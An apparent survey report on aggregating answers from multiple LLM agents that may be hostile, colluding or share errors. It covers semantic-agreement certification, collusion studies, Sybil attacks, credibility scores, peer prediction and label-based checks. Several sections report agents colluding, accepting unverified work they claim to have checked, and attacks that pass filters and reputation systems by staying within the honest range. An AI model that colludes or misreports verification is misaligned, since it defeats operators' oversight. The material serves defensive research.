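Agents can also give the same verdict for incompatible reasons. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to certify the reasons as well as the verdict. Ten agents, two of which may be Byzantine, decide whether evidence supports a climate claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. A sentence encoder turns each explanation into a vector, and the angle between two vectors measures how much the explanations differ.

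The protocol certifies a shared explanation if at least five agents with the same verdict wrote explanations within 0.65 radians (37 degrees) of one of those explanations. Five agents must also sign the result. If the explanations are too far apart, the protocol can certify only the verdict.

To test this filter, the researchers created attackers that agreed with most honest agents on the verdict and cited real evidence, but gave faulty reasoning. Some quietly changed the scope of a claim, for example by extending it to a longer period. Others drew conclusions that the evidence did not support.

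The honest explanations differed so much from one another that distance from their centre did not separate them well from the attacks. Half of the honest explanations were more than 0.53 radians from the centre, and a tenth were more than 0.99 radians away. The median distances for the four kinds of attack were only 0.58 to 0.85 radians. A limit loose enough to keep nine tenths of the honest explanations would also admit most of the attacks. In a pilot with 40 attacks on ten claims, the protocol included between 70 and 100 percent of the attacks of each kind in the group of explanations it certified.

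Xu and colleagues conclude that no filter based on meaning can work when honest agents differ this much. Their results suggest that a word filter, which compares the words in each explanation with those most other agents used, can do somewhat better. When they set each filter to reject 5 percent of honest explanations, the word filter caught 38 to 80 percent of attacks, depending on the kind, and the encoder caught 0 to 8 percent. An attacker might defeat the word filter by copying the honest agents' vocabulary while changing the meaning, but the researchers did not test this. The filter could also reject an honest agent that mentions something the others missed.

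A tighter output format made honest agents much more alike. In a separate pilot with eight claims, the researchers compared explanations of up to 120 words with fixed fields and with answers of at most six words:

| Format | Honest median | Honest 90th percentile | Attack median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Fixed fields | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Short answer | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

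The distances are in radians. With free text, the typical attack was just inside the range that covers nine tenths of honest explanations. With short answers it was well outside that range, but the encoder still caught only half of the attacks at the same 5 percent rejection rate. These attacks were also cruder than those in the first pilot. If honest answers are nearly identical strings, a program can compare them directly without an encoder.

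For the contract question, the operator could require each agent to report the verdict, the clause number, the party that may terminate and the notice period in separate fields. A program could then detect that two agents both answered "yes" but relied on different clauses.

### A tie that two attackers can win

Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in their own protocol. It broke ties in a published order: "support," then "refute," then "insufficient." On one claim, five honest agents chose "insufficient," while three honest agents and both Byzantine agents chose "support." The protocol broke the tie in favor of "support," found five sufficiently similar explanations and certified the honest minority's verdict, although the dataset's label was "insufficient."

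Two attackers were enough, although winning the vote outright would have taken three, because the protocol checked the winning margin only when it certified a verdict without an explanation. The researchers fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote for every certified verdict, with or without an explanation. On 50 claims, the change removed the only certificate that contradicted the honest agents' most common verdict and lowered the share of claims certified from 90 to 88 percent.

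Requiring a lead of one vote closes this loophole but doesn't guarantee that the winner had the most votes among honest agents. Suppose the honest agents split four for "insufficient," three for "support" and one for "refute." Two attackers can still make "support" win five to four. To rule this out, the lead must be larger than the number of Byzantine agents. Two attackers can add at most two votes to the winner, so a lead of three means the winner also led among the honest agents. With that requirement, the protocol certified only 72 percent of claims.

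At this stricter standard, checking explanations cannot certify any verdict that a vote requiring a lead of three would miss. The check requires at least seven of the ten agents to give similar explanations and the same verdict, and seven votes out of ten already give a lead of at least four. In the experiment, the two methods certified the same claims.

Even a correct certificate shows only what most of the honest agents concluded, and their most common verdict differed from the dataset's label on 14 of the 50 claims.

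### Models and sample sizes

Three of the six main studies chiefly measured how often a group selected the right answer to a question, and Xu and colleagues measured this only as a secondary check. Most samples were small, and many of the models were small or old:

| Study | Outcome measured | Models | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Agents Agree?* | Agreement | Qwen3 8B and 14B | 600 runs without adversaries, 25 per setting with them |
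| Anand and Pappas | Agreement | Llama 3.2 3B | 10 to 30 runs per setting on fully connected networks |
| Zheng and colleagues | Accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and 3.1 8B | 10 questions per task |
| Lee and colleagues | Accuracy | Qwen2.5 1.5B up to GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 or 100 questions in the main tests, full benchmarks in others |
| Jo and Park | Accuracy | Open workers up to 27B, mostly stronger evaluators | 100 questions |
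| Xu and colleagues | Agreement with honest agents and detection of corrupted reasoning, with accuracy as a secondary check | Mainly GPT-4o mini | 8 to 100 claims |

When a method succeeds in all ten runs of a test, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its success rate still extends down to 72 percent. That interval covers only chance variation between runs of the same test, and a new kind of attack could lower the success rate much further.

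Before using one of these methods, an operator should therefore test it on labelled questions from the pipeline's own work. The test should include an attacker that has the filter's details and runs on the same base model as the receiving agent. The operator should also measure the accuracy of a plain vote on the agents' first answers, and adopt the method only if it is more accurate.

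## Collusion and false identities

Collusion is coordination between agents to move the group's answer. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as a subset of agents coordinating to steer a system away from its intended objective. Collusion looks the same as correlated error in the agents' answers. If B, C and D all report that the contract doesn't allow termination without cause, they may share a blind spot, or someone who wants the contract to continue may control all three.

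When agents' errors are correlated because they share training, documents or prompts, their past answers are a fair guide to their future ones. But colluders can adapt to countermeasures. If an operator gives less weight to agents that often agree, colluders can disagree on questions that don't matter to them and agree only on the one that does.

The two cases also call for different weights. If B, C and D are copies that make honest mistakes, their shared "no" counts as one report, and the probability of "yes" is 71 percent. If they would have answered "no" whatever the contract contained, only A's report counts, and the probability of "yes" is 85 percent.

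The receiving agent doesn't have to know which case it faces, because it can allow for both. Suppose B, C and D err independently unless one party controls all three and wants "no," which has probability $c$. Their three noes multiply the odds on "no" by

$$\frac{0.343\,(1-c)+c}{0.027\,(1-c)+c}.$$

This factor is 12.7 if collusion is impossible and 5.6 if $c$ is 4 percent. A's "yes" multiplies the odds on "yes" by 5.67, so a 4 percent chance of collusion is enough to change the verdict from "no" to "yes".

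The operator needs to know the cause to fix the problem. Switching the agents to a different base model may remove a blind spot they share, but a party that controls three agents can probably corrupt their replacements too.

### Whether language-model agents collude

Agents collude readily when someone tells them to. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, ran debates among five GPT-4o agents, some of which had instructions to defend wrong answers. After one round of debate, a further model read the responses and chose the final answer. The table shows how often the attack turned a correct final answer into a wrong one:

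| Hostile agents | All push the same wrong answer | Each picks its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

Coordination appears to more than double the damage from three hostile agents, but it can't explain all of the difference between the two columns. They already differ by 7 points in the first row, where the single hostile agent has nobody to coordinate with. Each percentage is also based on only 53 or 54 questions.

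Three colluders out of five would win every majority vote, but the model that made the final choice resisted them fairly well by comparing evidence. Stronger models resisted better. When GPT-6 Astra filled every role, three colluders changed only 3.3 percent of the correct answers.

At most 3.3 percent of the honest agents that started with a right answer switched to a wrong one, but that figure may understate the colluders' influence. On one question, three colluders answered "Endgame" and the two honest agents correctly answered "Avatar." After the debate, the honest agents called the question inconclusive and ambiguous, and "Endgame" won. When the three hostile agents lied independently instead, both honest agents kept "Avatar," which won.

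The evidence that agents collude without being told to is weaker. Nakamura and colleagues gave groups of agents shared tasks, such as dividing up software work, and opened a private channel between two of them. They measured how much closer those two came to their own best outcomes than the rest of the group did. With ordinary instructions, the private channel increased this advantage for 11 of 19 models. If the channel had no effect and increases and decreases were equally likely, at least 11 models would show an increase about a third of the time. When the instructions told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the advantage increased for 15 models, which would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time.

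Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. They also found pairs that used their messages to plan collusion but often didn't act on the plan, so messages alone are a poor measure of collusion.

Rewards can produce collusion that nobody asked for. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, had pairs of agents check each other's work on Python functions. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs never fitted through the 200-character channel. The agents earned points for judging correctly whether the work was sound, and accepting it usually paid best. Pairs that received no reward never both accepted. Cahyono took 15 pairs per model that had learned to accept each other's work under the reward, then changed the conditions:

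| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stopped, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stopped, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. Replacing one agent brought the rate to zero only because the newcomer followed the rule; the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. For GPT-6 Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new.

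"Collusion" is a strong word for this behaviour, because the agents were adapting to a rule they could not satisfy. When Cahyono removed the character limit and planted faulty work, the agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. But a receiving agent that took their mutual approval as verification would still have been wrong about what they had checked.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether an agent colludes. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered agents secret tools that would give them an unfair advantage. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged the unfairness and accepted anyway, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused on grounds of fairness. But Claude accepted one of the tools every time when the offer used neutral wording. Operators therefore can't assume a model that refused to collude in one test will refuse in another.

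### Lies inside the honest range

Many defences work by finding reports that are far from the rest. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed how this fails in distributed learning, where many computers train one model together. The defences of the time, including Krum and trimmed means, were based on the assumption that an attacker has to make large changes to do harm. The paper's attack used small changes, all in a consistent direction, that stayed within the normal variation between honest computers. With a fifth of the computers corrupted, the attack cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50 percent. The attacker could estimate the normal variation from the corrupted computers' own data, without seeing the honest computers' data.

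The same thing can happen with cost estimates. Suppose five honest agents estimate the cost of ending a contract, in thousands of dollars, as 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, and two colluders both report 15. The median rises from 12 to 14. This is still inside the honest range, consistent with the guarantees for robust averages, and neither colluder stands out.

An error of $2,000 on one contract may not matter, but the same error repeated on 100 contracts adds up to $200,000. Independent random errors of about $2,000 each would mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about $20,000.

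Colluders have more room to skew their estimates when honest estimates vary widely. An operator can reduce that variation by giving all agents the same documents and defining exactly which costs to include. Comparing a sample of final estimates with the true costs would also reveal a consistent error, though it might not show which agents caused it.

### One party posing as many agents

Every voting rule assumes that the receiving agent can tell how many separate parties are voting. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proves that such attacks are always possible without a trusted authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic conditions.

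Asking all participants to solve a hard puzzle at the same time doesn't prove that they are separate, because a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests aren't simultaneous, it can pass them one after another and create as many identities as it likes. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either. If five members must vouch for each newcomer, five dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of false identities.

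False identities reduce the number of attackers a group can tolerate. Suppose a protocol works as long as fewer than a third of identities are hostile. If each hostile party can pose as five, the protocol works only if fewer than one party in eleven is hostile, because one hostile party and ten honest ones produce five hostile identities out of fifteen, which is a third.

Puzzles are an especially poor test for language-model agents, because anyone can rent the computing power to run more agents. An operator that creates every agent in a pipeline is already the trusted authority. An operator that accepts outside reports could give one vote to each company or person it can identify, however many agents they run. This works only if the identities are genuine. Similarly, giving each base model one vote failed to stop Berti-Equille's planted agents when each claimed to use a different model.

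### Reputation and credibility scores

A reputation system gives more weight to agents whose past reports were good. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent with a score of 0.5. After each question, the system rates the team's final answer with a reward $r$ between −1 and 1, and estimates each agent's contribution $s$ to that answer. The agent's score $C$ then changes to

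$$C_{\text{new}}=C_{\text{old}}\,(1+\eta\,s\,r),$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast scores change. Agents that contribute to good answers gain influence, and agents that contribute to bad ones lose it. In the paper's worked examples, the scores actually move as if $s$ were the agent's contribution minus an equal share. An agent that contributed less than its share to a wrong answer therefore gains.

The main tests used teams of five small models, three of which were told to introduce subtle errors. A coordinating model combined their answers. With Qwen2.5 7B in these roles, showing the coordinator the scores raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 65 to 75.5 percent. On multiple-choice questions about mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed around 31 percent whether one or four of the five agents were hostile.

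However, the hostile agents were not very determined. On grade-school mathematics, a simple majority vote did better than the scores, although three colluders would have won every vote if they had all given the same wrong answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues saw hostile agents switch to correct answers, either to avoid exposure or because honest agents had persuaded them.

The system can cope with a hostile majority because its feedback comes from outside the group. A trusted judge, GPT-4o mini, rated the answers, in some cases with access to the correct answer. Replacing it with Llama 3.2 3B cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 54 percent. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work. A better judge would help, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be simpler to have the judge do the task itself.

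Credibility scores work best against agents that are wrong often and visibly. They offer little protection against lies that fall within the range of honest reports, since a slightly wrong cost estimate may still earn a high reward. They may also encourage false identities, because an agent whose score has dropped to 0.2 can more than double its influence by returning under a new name with a score of 0.5. Starting newcomers near zero would remove that incentive, but it would also mean ignoring good new agents for a while.

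An agent can also build a good reputation on easy questions and then lie about an important one. Suppose each good answer raises its score by 2 percent and each bad one lowers it by 2 percent. After 30 good answers to easy questions, its score has risen from 0.50 to 0.91. If it then lies about a contract worth millions, its score falls only to 0.89, because the formula has no term for the stakes. An operator could make the penalty larger for important questions, but the penalty would still come after the damage. It is safer to limit how much any reputation can count on such questions and to require evidence that the receiving agent can check.

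### When most agents are hostile

If most agents are hostile, the reports alone aren't enough to determine which agents to believe. Suppose 30 of 100 agents are honest. Then 30 of the other 70 could agree with one another exactly as the honest agents do, but on different answers, and the pattern of agreement wouldn't distinguish the two groups.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that a modest number of one's own ratings can settle the matter. In their simplest setting, $n$ raters judge the quality of $n$ items on a scale from 0 to 1, and the aim is to find the best ones. Their theorem has these premises:

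- At least a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, meaning that their ratings match one's own on average.
- The reliable raters err independently.
- The others may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.
- Each rater judges up to $k$ randomly assigned items, and one rates about $k_0$ random items oneself.

Let $\beta$ be the fraction of items to select. With probability at least 99 percent, the method selects items whose average quality is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the truly best ones, provided that, up to constant factors,

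$$k\ge\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4},\qquad k_0\ge\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Neither number grows with $n$, so checking a million items requires no more ratings of one's own than checking a thousand. Halving $\alpha$, the share of reliable raters, multiplies the ratings required from each rater by eight but increases one's own ratings, $k_0$, only slightly, through the logarithm. Halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples $k_0$.

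The method's basic idea is to group raters who agree. The reliable raters should form one group containing at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total, and at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups can be that large. If 30 percent of raters are reliable, there are at most three such groups, and an agent can use its own ratings to choose which one to trust. The actual algorithm is more complicated because any two raters may have judged no items in common.

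For yes-or-no questions about contracts, a few labels could be enough to identify the more accurate group of agents. If one group is right 85 percent of the time and another 50 percent, the better group scores higher on 20 random labelled contracts about 99 percent of the time. The operator should choose those contracts after the agents have answered. Otherwise, colluders that know which ones the operator will check can answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

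The theorem limits the average error over many selected items, so it can't guarantee that the answer about any particular contract is correct. Colluders that behave well except on one important item could still get that item through. The assumption that reliable raters err independently is also hard to meet if they share a base model. A more general version of the theorem allows some reliable raters to be harsher than others, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order.

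### Peer prediction

Peer prediction tries to make honest reporting pay without using labels. It rewards a report for helping to predict other agents' reports, on the theory that an agent that has read the contract carefully can tell us something about what other readers will find. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. An additional model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one agent's answer $A_t$ before and after seeing another agent's answer $A_s$. The agent that gave $A_s$ earns

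$$\ln P(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln P(A_t).$$

Suppose the expert predicts accurately and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If all four contract agents err independently, A, the most reliable, earns an average of 0.040 for each agent whose answer it helps to predict, while B, C and D earn 0.022 each.

If B, C and D agree on an answer in advance, each one's report predicts the other two perfectly. Their average score rises to 0.48, while A still earns 0.040. They would earn almost as much, 0.46, if they ignored the contract and chose their shared answer by tossing a coin. Coordinated reports score higher than honest ones because the score measures how well reports predict one another.

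Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if all the agents and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. This means that no agent can expect to gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. It is also the equilibrium with the highest reward. Another theorem allows their beliefs to differ, as long as there are many agents and experts with beliefs drawn from the same population. Both theorems cover only agents that decide alone how to distort their answers, not agents that exchange answers before reporting.

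In the experiments, whether deceptive agents outscored honest ones depended on the share of deceivers. Among four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive agent scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest agents still scored better against two deceivers, and results were mixed with three. The deceptive agents had instructions to deceive but did not coordinate, so agents that collude might score higher.

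Peer prediction is more promising as a training method than as a way to settle a dispute about one contract, because the score affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent learns from it. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it using peer-prediction scores from an expert model with only 135 million parameters. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy.

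It is hard to choose the expert without known answers to check against. In one test, scores from an expert with 0.5 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, but with a 7-billion-parameter expert the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best one.

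## Which guarantees survive shared training data

Majority vote, truth discovery and peer prediction use only the agents' reports. No such method can guarantee a good answer if the agents may have learned the same mistakes from the same data. The proof also shows what extra information would help.

### Two worlds with the same reports

In the contract pool, suppose B, C and D always give the same answer, and A errs independently of them. The operator has a long log of yes-or-no questions but no labels. Two different worlds could have produced that log:

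| World | A's reliability | Reliability of B, C and D | A disagrees with the others | A is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is stronger | 85% | 70% | 36% of questions | 71% |
| B, C and D are stronger | 70% | 85% | 36% of questions | 29% |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A label-free rule uses only the reports and facts that are the same in both worlds, such as the name of each agent's base model.
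2. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, both worlds produce every pattern of reports equally often.
3. The rule therefore sides with A equally often in both worlds.
4. Siding with A is right in 71 percent of disagreements in one world and 29 percent in the other. For siding with B, C and D, the figures are reversed. Averaged over the two worlds, any rule is right in half of the disagreements.

All four agents are right together on 59.5 percent of questions, and getting half of the disagreements right adds another 18 points. So no label-free rule can be right more than 77.5 percent of the time in both worlds. An operator who knew which world they were in could follow the stronger side and be right 85 percent of the time.

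The same reasoning applies to a single unanimous answer. If all four agents say "no," either the contract lacks the clause or all four missed it. A rule that accepts their "no" when the clause is absent will also accept it when they all missed the clause.

If there were at least three separate, conditionally independent agents, one could argue that the two worlds aren't both possible, because the agents' agreement rates would fit only one set of reliabilities and its mirror image. But B, C and D amount to one agent here, and adding more agents doesn't help if they might share errors with either side.

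Label-free rules can still be worth using. An operator may have reason to believe that the largest group in a pool is also the weakest, and a rule based on that belief will often do well. But it depends on the belief being true, which the operator can't confirm from the reports.

### Whether "better than chance" is enough

With three or more independent agents, it helps to assume that agents are usually better than chance, so that most of them are probably right. This assumption rules out the mirror image, in which the right and wrong answers are swapped.

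Assuming that agents do better than guessing doesn't distinguish between the two worlds above, because every agent in both is right at least 70 percent of the time. In Berti-Equille's MMLU test, a real example of the problem, the weakest of the 13 agents scored 43 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four options, but Dawid and Skene's method still ranked the agents nearly in reverse. Ai and colleagues also assume that no agent is worse than guessing and suggest leaving out any that is, but an operator would generally need labels to find such agents.

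The assumption doesn't protect a majority vote either. If three agents are each wrong on 30 percent of questions, and nothing is known about how their errors are related, the majority can be wrong on up to 45 percent of questions. The three error rates add up to 90 percent, and the majority is wrong only when at least two agents are. The worst case occurs when errors always come in pairs, with each pair of agents wrong together on 15 percent of questions. The majority is then right 55 percent of the time, while each agent alone is right 70 percent of the time.

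For an odd number $n$ of agents with reliability $p$, the same count gives a worst-case error rate of

$$\frac{2n(1-p)}{n+1},$$

as long as this doesn't exceed 1. With 13 agents at 70 percent, the majority could be right as little as 44 percent of the time. More voters make the typical result better if their errors are independent, but they make the worst case worse.

### Counting base models instead of agents

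The Byzantine guarantees assume a limit on the number of faulty agents, which is the wrong thing to count if agents on one base model fail together. Hirt and Maurer replaced the number with a list of the groups that might fail at the same time. This report calls each group a fault set. The full list is an adversary structure, which *General adversaries in unconditional multi party computation* defines as the sets of players that can cheat together without breaking the protocol's security.

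In *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, Hirt and Maurer studied players who compute a joint result while keeping their inputs secret. They proved that perfect security against active cheating is possible if and only if no three fault sets cover all the players. Malkhi and Reiter used fault sets in a similar way for data stored on several servers.

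Agents that only need to agree on an answer face the same limit. No three fault sets may together cover every agent. If three did, a working protocol would let three agents, each simulating one set, agree despite one traitor, which is impossible. When any $f$ agents may fail, three fault sets cover up to $3f$ agents, so the condition becomes the familiar $n\ge 3f+1$.

By that formula, Berti-Equille's 13 agents tolerate four faults. But six of them ran on Llama 3.2, so a single flaw in that model could make more than four agents fail. Grouping the agents by base model gives fault sets of 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1. The three largest sets cover only 11 of the 13 agents, so the pool can reach agreement even if any one base model fails, including Llama 3.2.

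The operator could use this by choosing one agent per base model and running a classical algorithm among these five with $f=1$. The other agents would then adopt the answer that most of the five report. The algorithm could not tolerate two failed base models, because three pairs are enough to cover all five. A trusted program that collects the reports and gives each base model one vote could tolerate two failures, since the other three would outvote them.

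Fault sets can overlap. Berti-Equille's pool included two agents that retrieved documents before answering, one running on Llama and one on Qwen. If they searched the same collection, a poisoned document could mislead both, so the operator should list that pair as another fault set. Even with that set added, no three sets would cover the pool.

This guarantee is harder to maintain when agents make honest mistakes. If five base models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions, independently, more than one is wrong on 26 percent of questions and more than two on 5.8 percent. Voting by base model is also less accurate than Condorcet's theorem appears to imply. The majority of thirteen independent agents, each right 70 percent of the time, is right 93.8 percent of the time. If the agents on each base model are copies of one another, the majority of the five base models' votes is right 83.7 percent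 of the time.

These figures assume that the five base models err independently. If all five learned the same mistake from shared pretraining data, one fault set contains every agent, and the condition fails however many agents or base models there are. The agents can still follow the protocol and agree, but their answer will be wrong.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.402 between models from the same family and 0.380 between models from different families. All 15 models missed the same 6 of 200 questions. Models failed together more often than pairwise correlations predicted, even when Chen kept only one model per provider. Shared training data could explain this, but so could questions that are hard for any model. Either way, five base models provide less protection than five models that failed independently would.

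### When to rely on one agent

An operator may know how reliable each agent is but not how their errors are related. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) analyse this situation in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, first circulated as *Robust Merging of Information*. They look for the rule with the best guarantee, meaning the highest expected payoff under the worst possible correlation.

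Their main theorem covers decisions with two possible truths and two possible actions. The decision maker knows how often each source gives each report under each truth, but nothing about how the sources are correlated. Under those conditions, using only the best source is always optimal. It is the only optimal strategy if one source is strictly better than the others and every source can give each of its reports under either truth.

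In the contract example, following A guarantees 85 percent accuracy, and no rule can guarantee more. Suppose each of the other agents repeats A's answer 78.6 percent of the time and reverses it otherwise. Each is then right 70 percent of the time, as the operator measured, but their reports add no information to A's, so no way of combining the four reports can be more accurate than A's alone.

The theorem also holds when neither source is a noisier version of the other. In one example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu, and a treatment is worth 30 for Covid and −20 for flu. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, while a fever occurs in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Treating everyone with a cough yields 8.5 on average, and treating everyone without a fever yields 6.5. Each symptom carries information that the other lacks, but no rule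 that uses both can guarantee more than 8.5.

In the proof, each way of using a single source is a point showing how often the decision maker acts under each possible truth. Under the worst correlation between sources, having all of them allows only mixtures of these points. A mixture's payoff is the weighted average of its points' payoffs, so no mixture does better than the best single point, which uses only one source.

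With more actions, several sources can be useful. Suppose a second treatment suits flu, with the payoffs reversed. Using the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment guarantees 17, while using either symptom for both guarantees only 15. When there are two possible truths, the number of sources the decision maker needs is at most the number of actions minus one. An operator choosing between ending the contract, asking a lawyer and doing nothing would therefore need at most two agents. With three or more possible truths, even a choice between two actions may require several sources.

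An operator who knows only that shared training data causes the correlation between agents' reports can't rule out any pattern of correlation. De Oliveira and colleagues show that if a common origin is the only cause, every pattern is still possible, because the origin could contain all the reports in advance.

Measuring the correlation helps because an operator who knows how B, C and D err together can treat the group as one source. If their errors are independent, their majority is right 78.4 percent of the time, so A is still the best source. If each were 80 percent reliable, their majority would be right 89.6 percent of the time, and the operator should follow it instead of A.

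Relying on one agent is cautious, as covariance intersection is for numerical estimates. If all four contract agents were independent, the best weighted vote would be right 87.9 percent of the time, so ignoring B, C and D would lower accuracy by 2.9 points. The rule suits a policy that an operator sets in advance for many contracts, because the theorem assumes a worst-case correlation that is fixed before any reports arrive. The operator must also know which agent is best, which they couldn't tell from the log in the two-worlds example. If the operator knows each reliability only within a range, the rule is to follow the agent with the best guaranteed performance.

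### Contradictions that prove a shared error

A contradiction can sometimes reveal a shared error without labels. Gorbett and colleagues studied how often two models that judge whether claims are true both accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement. As with any joint error, its rate is the product of the two models' error rates plus an amount that grows with the correlation between their errors.

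Two models' individual error rates don't determine how often both accept the same false claim. If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent, both accept 0.5 percent when their errors are independent, but this can rise to 5 percent when their errors overlap. Measuring any of these rates directly requires claims labeled as true or false.

Gorbett and colleagues get around this by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. Each model judges the claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and nobody needs to know which. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one, so the share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on false agreement.

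For example, suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the check proves 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the check misses the shared error.

The hardest errors to catch are shared flips, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Because their verdicts are consistent, they look just like correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no label-free check can do better without further assumptions. If the true and false claims were swapped, correct agreement would become a shared flip, but every verdict would stay the same. This is the two-worlds argument applied to one pair of claims.

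The models' text answers tended towards "yes," which produced many contradictions. With this bias corrected, the check caught between 30 and 78 percent of false agreement, depending on the dataset. On three of the four datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the check's proven lower bound was only 2 to 11 percent. Training a model to be consistent makes the bound less useful, because the model stops contradicting itself but may still be wrong.

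In the contract example, an operator could ask B and C separately whether the contract allows termination without cause and whether it forbids such termination. The questions must name the same party and the same version of the contract, because otherwise both claims could be true and accepting both would prove nothing.

Mixing model families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly reduced false agreement, because correlation accounts for only about half of it. The rest comes from the error rates. Among the three families with more than one model, the two parts changed as follows:

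| Part of false agreement | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Total | 9.8% | 8.9% |

These figures come from one method of reading the models' internal activations. Another method put the total at 8.4 percent for both kinds of pair. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so an operator should measure the pair it plans to use.

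### How many labels are enough

The two worlds produce the same reports but have different correct answers, so labels can distinguish them. The number of labels needed depends on the gap between the agents' accuracies.

Suppose one agent is 0.2 more accurate than another, for example 85 percent against 65 percent. On each labelled question, score 1 if only the stronger agent is right, −1 if only the weaker one is, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $n$ independent scores is likely to fall below its expected value. For scores between −1 and 1, it gives

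$$P(\text{average}\le 0.2-t)\le e^{-nt^2/2}.$$

The labels fail to identify the stronger agent only if the average is zero or less, which means $t=0.2$. For 95 percent confidence, the probability of this must be at most 0.05:

$$e^{-0.02n}\le0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{0.02}\approx149.8.$$

So 150 labelled questions are enough. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap:

| Difference in accuracy | Labels that guarantee 95% confidence |
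|---|---|
| 0.30 | 67 |
| 0.20 | 150 |
| 0.10 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 2,397 |

Comparing more agents adds little to the number of labels needed. With 13 agents, 275 labels are enough to be 95 percent sure that the agent scoring highest on them is less than 0.2 below the best agent.

The calculation makes no assumption about how the agents' errors are related, so it still holds if they share training data. It requires correct labels and questions drawn at random from the work the agents will do. It is also conservative, since about 30 labels would give 95 percent confidence if the agents are right 85 and 65 percent of the time and err independently. This helps explain why 20 labels were enough to find a good agent in Berti-Equille's pool, where the gaps between base models were large.

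The operator can use fewer labels by checking only disagreements. In the two-worlds example, A and the copies differ in accuracy by 0.15, so the formula requires labelling 267 randomly chosen cases. But when they disagree, one side is right 71 percent of the time and the other 29 percent, a gap of about 0.42, so labelling 35 randomly chosen disagreements is enough.

This shortcut misses errors that all the agents share, since those occur when the agents agree, so the operator also has to label some unanimous answers. If 100 randomly chosen unanimous answers are all correct, the error rate among such answers is below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. Getting that limit below 1 percent takes 299 randomly chosen answers, all correct.

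### How many labels a model judge can save

A model judge can grade thousands of answers with little effort, but its grades are also reports and may contain the same mistakes. One remedy is to compare the judge's grades with true labels on a small sample, estimate its bias, and correct the remaining grades.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. An estimate that would take 150 labels without a judge still takes at least 75 with one. The reductions in their experiments were even smaller.

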